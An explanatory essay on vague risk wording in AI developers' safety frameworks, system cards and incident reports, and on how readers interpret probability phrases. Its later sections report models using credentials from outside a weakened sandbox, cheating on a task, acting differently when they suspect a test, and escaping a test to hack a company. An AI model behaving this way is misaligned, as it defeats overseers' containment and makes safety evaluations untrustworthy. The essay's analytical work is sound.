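# Vague wording in AI developers' risk and incident reports, and what it reveals or hides about uncertainty

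## AI developers' risk documents and the claim about their wording

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable AI models publish documents about how dangerous those models are. They write mainly about severe dangers: a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks, or be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or acts in ways its developer did not intend and would reject. Some of the results are numbers, such as the share of test questions a model answered correctly, but many of the main judgments are expressed only in words. Developers write that a risk is "very low", or that they "cannot rule out" some ability, and leave readers to decide what that means.

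Vague wording in AI developers' risk documents may carry information, though readers could discount it as filler. Developers probably know more about the remaining danger than their figures show, and their choice of words might convey some of that knowledge. Whether it does depends partly on what the documents are, who writes them and under what obligations.

### Five kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for, what test results would make it act, and what it would do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025. The frameworks have different names (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI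 a Preparedness Framework) but mostly work the same way. The developer names a threat and describes the ability a model would need to make it serious. It then tests for that ability and commits to strengthening safeguards or holding the model back if the model has it.

OpenAI, for instance, sets its "High" threshold for biology at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known threats. Deciding how much help is meaningful takes judgment. Such thresholds are common. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of the leading companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, includes the complaint that their frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". Each developer's own staff write its framework, and review is also largely internal, though most companies express some intention to involve their boards or outside parties.

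A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. AI developers borrowed the form from older safety-critical engineering, where the builder writes the case and a reviewer looks for the step where the argument fails. AI developers have produced few so far. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic had published sketches of such arguments about misalignment but had never prepared a complete one, and that they knew of none from its competitors.

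A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, abilities and safeguards. It grew out of the model card, a shorter form that dates from 2019, and people still use both names for much the same document, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The cards have become much longer. OpenAI's card for GPT-3 in 2020 was one page, and its card for GPT-5 in August 2025 was about 60. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has more than 200 pages, according to *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026). Readers, who include auditors, regulators, journalists and businesses that build on the model, can check only part of what the cards report. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the best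 benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal testing tools or on very large amounts of computing power. It added that this is common across the industry, and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google on some points.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer judges the overall danger from its models. Bowman and three colleagues wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, chiefly by the model Claude Opus 4. Two other people at the company reviewed it, and METR reviewed it from outside. Bowman and colleagues avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the level of risk they saw, not arguing that it had fallen below a level fixed in advance. Both review teams endorsed their assessment of the level but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it. The reviewers had also seen evidence that the published report leaves out,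 so other readers have to rely on the text and the reviewers' opinion of it.

An incident report is a published account of something that went wrong with a model, in testing or in use. The developer usually writes it, because the developer holds the records of what the model did. There is no standard reviewer for these reports.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the enacted text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* has the publication duties as of 1 January 2026. The Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

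The European Union's AI Act sets obligations for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Companies can meet these obligations by following a Code of Practice or in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The table follows the Code's wording in the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In the Code, a "Model Report" is the file that a company gives the EU's AI Office before it puts a model on the market.

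| Document | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish it, review it yearly, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days | Full text goes to the AI Office; the public gets a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Safety case | No duty | No duty by that name, but the Model Report must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable |
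| System card | Developers must publish a transparency report by the time of release; a system card can serve | Model Report goes to the AI Office; the public gets a summary on the same condition |
| Risk report | Large developers send the state a confidential summary of risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months | No separate document; companies generally update the Model Report for their most capable models every six months |
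| Incident report | Goes to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Goes to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Neither set of rules requires developers to publish a number for the risk. SB 53 calls for summaries of risk assessments and their results but does not specify a format. Under the Code, companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be qualitative, and the drafters give "moderate" and "probability: unlikely" as acceptable examples.

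The Code requires companies to explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, and to justify the safety margin they have allowed for errors in their own assessment. These explanations go into the Model Report, but companies need only include "high-level descriptions" of the results in the public version. So where companies follow the Code, a fuller statement of what they are unsure about should exist, but the public may see only a summary of it.

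Under SB 53, a developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. This could deter a company from calling a serious risk "low". It could equally lead the company's lawyers to prefer words to numbers, since "low" is harder to prove false than "one in ten thousand".

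Readers outside government can learn least from incident reports. The reports that SB 53 requires are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, beginning in 2027. The Act also defines reportable incidents narrowly, mostly requiring death, injury or catastrophic harm. It did not cover the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the detailed accounts available to the public are ones that developers chose to publish.

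These rules are still changing. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), describes two new California statutes that set up a state-recognised system of independent AI audits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence, in which the state trusts companies to disclose what they know about risk and gives public bodies some power to check. On that reading, the law's usefulness depends a good deal on how much companies reveal when they describe risk in words.

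### Residual risk, in figures and in words

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Suppose tests show that a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen, and the developer adds a filter that blocks most such requests. The residual risk then depends on how often the filter fails, how many people try to get past it, how far they would have got without the model, and how much harm would follow. The developer can measure the model's skill and, with more difficulty, the filter's failure rate, but it has to rely on judgement for most of the rest. The Code requires the Model Report to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the model at its full ability.

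Published documents mix measurement with judgment. METR recounts that when Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, it measured the model's accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, and qualitatively assessed how helpful the model was to novices. In the summary of Anthropic's later sabotage report, Bowman and colleagues put the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible" and said they were "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, but attached no probability to either statement.

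One section of OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, an older model, mixes detailed measurement with vague wording. The company measured how far the model's arguments shifted people's opinions, both immediately and a week later, and compared the effect with that of human persuaders. It then judged that the model "marginally" crossed from low to medium risk. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* examines this pairing of measurement and judgment. The level of detail also varies within a card. Khuu and colleagues identified 74 claims in the GPT-5 card and traced them to 22 implied requirements. Twenty-nine of the claims concerned chemical and biological dangers, where OpenAI described its tests in detail, but on users' emotional dependence they found mainly a statement that OpenAI intended to do more research.

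### The argument and what would count against it

The claim that this wording informs readers rests on four premises:

1. Readers can recover meaning from imprecise words, so that "very low" leaves them with something close to the belief its author held.
2. The published numbers leave out uncertainty that the authors have.
3. That uncertainty affects how the authors write.
4. The effect survives the authors' interest in reassuring readers.

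If all four premises hold, a careful reader can learn something about residual risk from the wording that they could not have learned from the numbers. Because the argument needs all four, someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance that they all hold at only about 41% (0.8⁴). The premises can also be partly true, and they may hold for one company's documents but not for another's.

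The claim is an inference from research in other fields, mainly on economic forecasts, analysts' reports and how people interpret words for probability. No study of AI developers' documents appears to have tested it directly. Cyrek (2026), in *Coordinating Meaning with AI System Cards*, calls system cards an "understudied" genre, and researchers who study safety frameworks have mostly graded their contents. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. A direct test would be hard to run. An economist can compare the tone of a growth forecast with the growth that followed, but the absence of a catastrophe reveals little about whether a developer was right to call it very unlikely.

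It would be doubtful that readers can recover a phrase's meaning if they inferred widely different probabilities from it, or probabilities far from the author's. Readers don't have to agree on exact figures for the argument to hold. It might be enough for them to rank phrases in the same order as authors do, so that they notice when a company moves from "very low" to "low".

The premise about the numbers would fail if developers published ranges wide enough to cover their doubts, including doubts about whether their tests measure the right thing. It would also fail if they had no doubts beyond what the figures cover, but that is hard to reconcile with a phrase like "moderately confident".

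If house style, templates or legal advice determine a document's wording, that wording may reveal little about its authors' uncertainty. Model cards for openly downloadable models provide some evidence of this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted safety-related keywords and found that the counts were more closely associated with the developer than with the model's popularity or technical characteristics. This is a reason not to compare one company's "low" with another's. It is a weaker reason not to compare one company's successive documents, because the house style stays roughly fixed. Keyword counts are also a crude measure of how authors express doubt.

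The argument would fail if developers, who have an interest in reassuring readers, were least forthcoming when the news was worst. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to a direct study of this. It followed 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. An AI model did the first round of coding and no human coded independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. These are also omissions from lists of changes, and a company might not mention a weakened commitment but still write candidly about risk. Even so, companies were less open about weakenings than strengthenings, which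 is the pattern most damaging to the argument. The pattern is not uniform across the industry. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision of its policy since version 2.2, so readers can find each change.

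## Kinds of imprecise wording and how readers interpret them

The argument's first premise is that readers can tell what an author meant by an imprecise phrase, but whether they can depends on the phrase. "Low", "may" and "moderately confident" are imprecise in different ways, and readers agree much more about what some kinds of wording mean than others.

### Six kinds of wording

A vague word has borderline cases. A one-in-a-million chance is clearly low and an even chance clearly isn't, but no exact figure marks where "low" stops applying. An ambiguous word has two or more separate meanings, and the reader has to pick one. "Risk" is ambiguous because some writers use it for the probability of harm and others for probability and severity combined. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is a low risk if "risk" means probability, and arguably a high one if it includes severity. Authors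 can remove an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend, but "low" is still vague when it clearly describes a probability. General wording covers many cases within clear limits. For example, "below 10%" is true of both 9% and 0.001%.

A likelihood word, such as "unlikely", stands for a probability. A confidence statement describes how well supported a judgment is. For example, someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and someone who has just picked up a bent coin may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but only the first can be confident in that figure. A hedge, such as "we believe" or "may", weakens the author's commitment to a claim. These categories overlap with vagueness and ambiguity. "Unlikely", for instance, is both a likelihood word and vague.

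Hedges are hard to interpret because they may or may not change the odds a sentence expresses. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay for his fellow CIA analysts, Sherman Kent considered the phrase "we believe it likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, the combination would mean about 56% (0.75 × 0.75). Kent thought that almost no writer meant this, and that people added "we believe" out of modesty. But he also listed "we believe" as a synonym for "probable" when used alone, and in that case it does express the odds.

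### Four hard phrases

"We cannot rule out that the model could help a novice make a pathogen" means only that the evidence does not exclude the possibility. It can be true whether the probability is 0.1% or 60%. Kent reserved the bare word "possible" for such cases, where the analyst has no basis for odds but wants the reader to prepare. The developer may have run good tests and seen worrying results, or it may have had no good test to run. The wording also depends on the developer's standard of proof, because a developer that demands near-certainty will be unable to rule out many risks.

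"We found no evidence of hidden goals" describes what the author has seen, so it can be true even if the model has hidden goals. An author who barely looked could truthfully write it, so how much it should reassure a reader depends on how likely the tests were to catch hidden goals. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% belief that the model has hidden goals, and the tests never raise false alarms. If the tests would catch hidden goals nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the reader's estimate to about 1%. If they would catch them only one time in five, the estimate falls to about 8%.

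Bowman and colleagues used wording close to "very low but not negligible" for the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The phrase gives vague upper and lower bounds. The lower bound depends on the stakes, because a negligible risk is one small enough to ignore, and even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe may be too large to ignore. A reasonable reader could take the phrase to mean anything from 0.01% to a few percent. It would be false if the author considered the risk either negligible or substantial, but an outsider would need the author's private estimates to show that.

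"We hold this judgment with some uncertainty" is a confidence statement that doesn't indicate how probable the event is. It would be false only if the author were certain, and almost every judgment about the future involves some uncertainty, so on its own the sentence conveys almost nothing. But if an author attaches it to only one judgment out of ten, a reader can reasonably guess that this judgment has weaker support than the others.

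A catastrophe would not prove any of these statements false, because the developer could still say that it had found no evidence, or that very unlikely things sometimes happen. Readers therefore can't learn what the phrases mean from how events turn out, at least not for rare disasters, and have to rely on whatever regularities exist in how people use them.

### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about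 20% to about 80%. This is an anecdote about a small board, but it shows that people can agree on a phrase while holding very different estimates of the risk.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart of five terms: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They had first tried eleven grades, but decided their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. Some analysts liked the chart and others laughed at it. Kent's most serious opponents, whom he called "poets", thought that writing about uncertain affairs could convey only a general sense, and that many readers would miss a more exact meaning anyway. Kent gave up on getting the agencies to adopt an official vocabulary.

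David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts gave each of 41 expressions a probability from 0 to 100, in steps of 10, or marked it as not applicable. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one.

| Expression | Analysts' most common reading | Analysts within 10 points of it |
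|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

These professionals largely agreed on the plain likelihood words but not on hedges or expressions of possibility. Readers will probably also disagree about "cannot rule out", which is closer to "possibly" than to "unlikely". About a third of respondents refused to put any figure on the words for amounts, "significant" and "substantial". Policy officers tended to assign the expressions lower probabilities than the analysts did. Wark ran the survey informally and thought that its conditions could have introduced some bias. The survey's scale, in steps of ten, also cannot distinguish 1% from 5%, which limits its use for AI risk.

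### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, went further than Kent could and gave its likelihood words official definitions. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out this scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
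|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 5% probability is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The boundaries are also meant to be fuzzy.

A separate scale covers confidence, with five steps from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a step by judging the evidence (its type, amount, quality and consistency) and how far it agrees. Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors that confidence is not a probability. They also wanted authors to give a likelihood for an event only when confidence is high or very high, and authors who do so need not state their confidence. A "very unlikely" with no stated confidence in an IPCC report should therefore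 rest on good evidence. A reader can't assume the same of a bare "very low" from an AI developer that has no such rule.

In their summary, Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals. In terms of the two scales, this could mean that they put the probability at perhaps 75%, or that they thought it much higher but had only middling evidence. An IPCC author would have had to say which they meant.

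Even experts who have contributed to IPCC reports do not fully separate the confidence and likelihood scales. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked such experts what probability range they attached to "likely" and "very unlikely". The experts gave wider ranges when the phrase came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", and their ranges only partly matched the official ones. Widening a range when the evidence is weaker is sensible, and it suggests that expert readers do take confidence statements into account.

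### What readers do with the definitions

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how ordinary readers interpret the IPCC's probability phrases. The participants, 223 people recruited around the University of Illinois, read 13 sentences drawn from the IPCC's 2007 report, some slightly altered. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest plausible values. One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the official table of definitions at any time. A third saw the official numerical range beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

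The table helped only a little. About 6% of the ranges people gave for the four main terms fell entirely within the official ranges without the table, and about 14% did with it. Printing numbers in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Readers mostly erred towards the middle of the scale. In a sentence about past temperatures, a quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, although the official minimum is 90%.

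The results for low probabilities were worse. Among people who saw no numbers in the text, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely", and 64% put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order, compared with 50% of those who saw numbers. This counts against the fallback version of the premise, that readers need only rank phrases as authors do. The wording of the sentences may have caused some of the confusion, because three of the six that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not", as in "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent".

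*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a much larger study, confirmed the pull towards the middle. It summarised almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. Readers who make this error think a danger described as "very unlikely" is more probable than the author does. Budescu and his colleagues also redrew the definitions to fit ordinary usage, deriving new boundaries from American answers and testing them on British and Australian ones. About 40% of readings matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the official scale, so most readings still didn't match.

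Translation may add to the problem. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' were, and varied more from reader to reader.

### Severity, base rates and politeness

Readers also interpret the same phrase differently depending on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments showing that people take a phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. When base rates are equal, they take it to mean a higher probability if the consequences are severe. In a 2006 study by Bonnefon and Villejoubert, for instance, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, though the two conditions were equally common.

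Politeness may explain part of this. Speakers hedge to soften bad news, and do so more with people of higher status and when the consequences are serious. Listeners who know this will assume the probability is higher than the words suggest. A catastrophe caused by AI would be unprecedented and severe, so the base-rate effect should lower readers' estimates and the severity effect should raise them. No one appears to have measured the net effect for AI developers' risk and incident reports. Readers may also disagree about why a company hedges. Someone who thinks it is softening bad news will read "possible" as more probable than someone who thinks its lawyers add such words to everything.

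### Words and numbers in decisions

Imprecise wording can change what people do even when they understand it correctly. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, had 200 people in Britain draw lottery tickets that paid either 200 pence or nothing. They gave 51 participants the chance of winning as a number and the other 149 as an IPCC phrase. Each participant then named the lowest price they would accept for the ticket.

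Bodenberger and Thommes compared people who saw a number with people who saw a phrase and read it roughly as intended. Those who saw "likely" asked for about 23 pence less than those who saw "75%". The gap between "about as likely as not" and "50%" was about 14 pence. This is probably because people dislike not knowing the odds, and a word leaves them unsure even when their guess is right. The difference was not statistically significant at low probabilities, which matter most for AI risk. The experiment also involved small gains rather than large losses, so it is weak evidence about how a regulator or a business would respond to "very low risk".

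The IPCC defines "exceptionally unlikely" as a probability of at most 1%. The median participant in the study took it to mean 5%, and the average answer was about 10%, with answers ranging from 0 to 95%. Even the answers counted as roughly correct went as high as 10%.

### Language models as readers

Anyone tracking wording across hundreds of developers' documents will probably use a language model to score it. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on 11 probability expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities, including "unlikely" and "improbable". The gap was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The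 models also disagreed with one another most about this word.

Petridis and colleagues then checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, and in a separate query asked what number the phrase stood for. The best model, GPT-5.5, was off by 4.5 points on average. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse. Asking models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent but made the models disagree more with each other. A scoring project should therefore use one capable model throughout and treat its scores more as a ranking than as probabilities.

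This test used single words without context, which is easier than reading a risk report. Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Belem and colleagues that models assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it accompanies a statement they treat as true, and that this effect is much larger in models than in people. A model's score for "an attack is unlikely" might therefore partly reflect its own estimate of how likely the attack is.

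Confidence statements may be harder still. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated predictions and had them choose one phrase for the likelihood and another for the certainty. Given the same input, the models mostly repeated their choices, but those choices often didn't follow the order of the underlying numbers, especially for certainty. Most of the models were small, and choosing a phrase is a different task from reading one, so the result is only a reason for caution about using models to score phrases like "moderately confident".

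### Fixed terms for AI safety

Some AI safety researchers have proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's terms, particularly in writing for the public. Climate scientists have used such terms for decades in an equally contentious field, and with a shared vocabulary, readers could apply what they learn from one document to the next. Supporters accept that numbers are often better still. They also see a problem at the extremes. The lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, which is too wide a range for catastrophes. A 1% chance each year adds up to nearly 10% over a decade, while a 0.01% chance adds up to about 0.1%.

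The main objection to defining probability terms in a key is that readers ignore it. Participants in Budescu and colleagues' experiment had the definitions one click away and still mostly misread the terms. Someone looking up one passage in a 200-page system card is probably less likely to check a glossary. Printing the range beside the word every time, as in "very unlikely (1–5%)", largely meets this objection. Budescu recommended it to the IPCC, and according to Fordham University, where he works, it doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms in the multi-country study. Readers in the 2009 experiment also gave narrower estimates when the ranges were narrower, so writers could use the width of the range to show how much they know.

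Companies may not want to give numbers. Bodenberger and Thommes cite a body of research in which people generally prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them in words, partly because a vague forecaster keeps more credibility after a mistake. Even a numerical range can leave out model uncertainty, the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

### One word, and a change of word

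A reader can usually tell from a single likelihood word whether the author thinks an event is more or less likely than not, and very roughly by how much. In Bodenberger and Thommes's experiment, readings of "unlikely" averaged about 27% with a standard deviation of 12 points. That is precise enough to distinguish "unlikely" from "likely", but not to distinguish 5% from 1%, let alone from 0.01%, and most of the argument about catastrophic risk concerns probabilities in that range. A reader learns little more from "cannot rule out" or "possible" than that the author has not dismissed the danger. The first premise therefore holds loosely for likelihood words and hardly at all for expressions of possibility. Confidence statements fall somewhere between, at least for expert readers.

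When the same author changes a word from one document to the next, the change should be easier to interpret. Budescu and colleagues found that each reader interpreted words fairly consistently from sentence to sentence, and that the wide differences were between readers. A reader who always takes the author's words too high will do so in both documents, so much of the error cancels out. Suppose an author uses "very low" for 1% and "low" for 5%, and a reader takes them to mean 10% and 20%. The reader gets both levels wrong and thinks the risk has doubled when it has risen fivefold, but still correctly concludes that it has risen.

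A change in wording between two documents is evidence of a change in the estimated risk only if both describe the same danger and the author's usage has stayed the same. The members of Kent's board had very different odds in mind for one phrase, so a new drafter could change the word even if the risk had not changed. The comparison is also easier if the two phrases share a stem, as "low" and "very low" do, because a move from "very low" to "cannot rule out" has no clear direction. The reversals in the 2009 experiment suggest some caution even about shared stems, though its participants were comparing sentences about different events, and none of these experiments gave readers successive reports by one author. An unchanged word is weaker evidence than a changed one, because an author's estimate can change a lot and still count as "low".

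## What the published numbers measure and what they leave out

The figures that developers publish cover much less than they know about the remaining danger, so their choice of words can add information. Most of these figures are test results rather than probabilities of harm, which developers seldom publish.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built" ("evals" are tests), so the claim is only as sound as the tests. Safety frameworks have a similar limitation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that they set thresholds for what a model can do, which is a source of risk, but not for the risk itself.

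In one biology test of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, teams of experts wrote reports with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. He describes the general method as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe", and adds that it usually leads to good decisions.

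### A rate of 3.1%

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.2 stays within its limits when it works on its own. Testers put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, and counted how often it used credentials or files from outside. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that it did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same line. The fall from 39% is probably too large to be noise, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% could easily be noise. Even with 1,000 scenarios per model, each rate would have a margin of error of about one percentage point either way.

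A bigger doubt is whether the model behaved as it would have outside a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also looked for unvoiced suspicion. In a separate set of behavioural tests, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it. The judge found that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures come from the system card as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises the card for giving almost no estimate of which way the choices changed, or by how much.

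Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a task built to tempt it into cheating. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). If suspicion had lowered the sandbox rate by the same proportion as the line did for Fable 5.2, the rate without suspicion would be about 15%. However, this was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

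*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect purposes moved them in opposite directions. This may be why peralice's added line had such an effect, since the line hinted at the benchmark's purpose. Given Hsu and Arnesen's results, the 3.1% could be too high.

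Anthropic expresses in prose a doubt about what its 3.1% figure means, but that doubt does not change the figure.

### From a test rate to a risk estimate

Even if the model behaved in the sandbox exactly as it does elsewhere, 3.1% would be a long way from a probability of harm. To get from one to the other, someone has to estimate:

1. how often the model would do the same in real use, when it may not suspect a test;
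2. how often real work gives it a similar opening, given that the testers weakened this sandbox on purpose;
3. how many tasks it carries out in a year;
4. how often such an act would cause serious harm if nothing stopped it;
5. how often monitoring or other safeguards would stop it in time;
6. how bad the harm would be.

The developer knows how many tasks the model does and can measure some of the other inputs, but the rest involve a lot of guesswork. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model does ten million tasks a year and one in 10,000 offers a similar opening. That makes 1,000 openings. If the 3.1% rate carries over, the model takes 31 of them, and if one in 1,000 of those causes serious harm despite the safeguards, the expected number of serious incidents is 0.031 a year, or one every 32 years. Now suppose that three of these inputs (the share of tasks with an opening, the rate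 in real use and the share of taken openings that end in serious harm) could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The answer could then be anything from one incident in 32,000 years to 31 a year, a range so wide that the margin of error on the 3.1% hardly matters.

Figures from real use involve less guesswork because they measure actual behaviour, so the first two steps matter less. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and that they were attempts to complete the user's task, with no sign of an independent goal. But 0.01% of a billion responses is 100,000, and the danger depends on what the actions could lead to.

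### The chance that the argument is wrong

Someone could estimate each of these steps carefully and still get the wrong answer, because the argument misses a route to harm or relies on a test that measures the wrong thing. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg set out a simple way to allow for this:

P(harm) = P(argument sound) × P(harm if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(harm if flawed)

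Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then:

P(harm) = 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The total risk is about 1.1 in 100,000, or 11 times the argument's own figure, and the possibility of a flaw accounts for about nine-tenths of it. Refining the original calculation would lower the total only to 1.0 in 100,000, even if it cut the argument's own figure to zero.

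If the argument is flawed, the assessor can't rely on it and has to fall back on whatever else they know, though the catastrophe may still not happen. Careful people make such mistakes. American physicists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

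The chance of harm if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate, because the assessor can no longer rely on the argument, which was their best source of information. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the chance of harm in that case is one in ten, the total comes to about one in 1,000. If that chance is instead one in 100,000, the flaw hardly matters. The formula is therefore less useful for calculating risk than for showing that a very small probability is believable only if the argument behind it is very reliable. Arguments about AI risk are new and few outsiders have tried to break them, so they probably fail more than 1% of the time.

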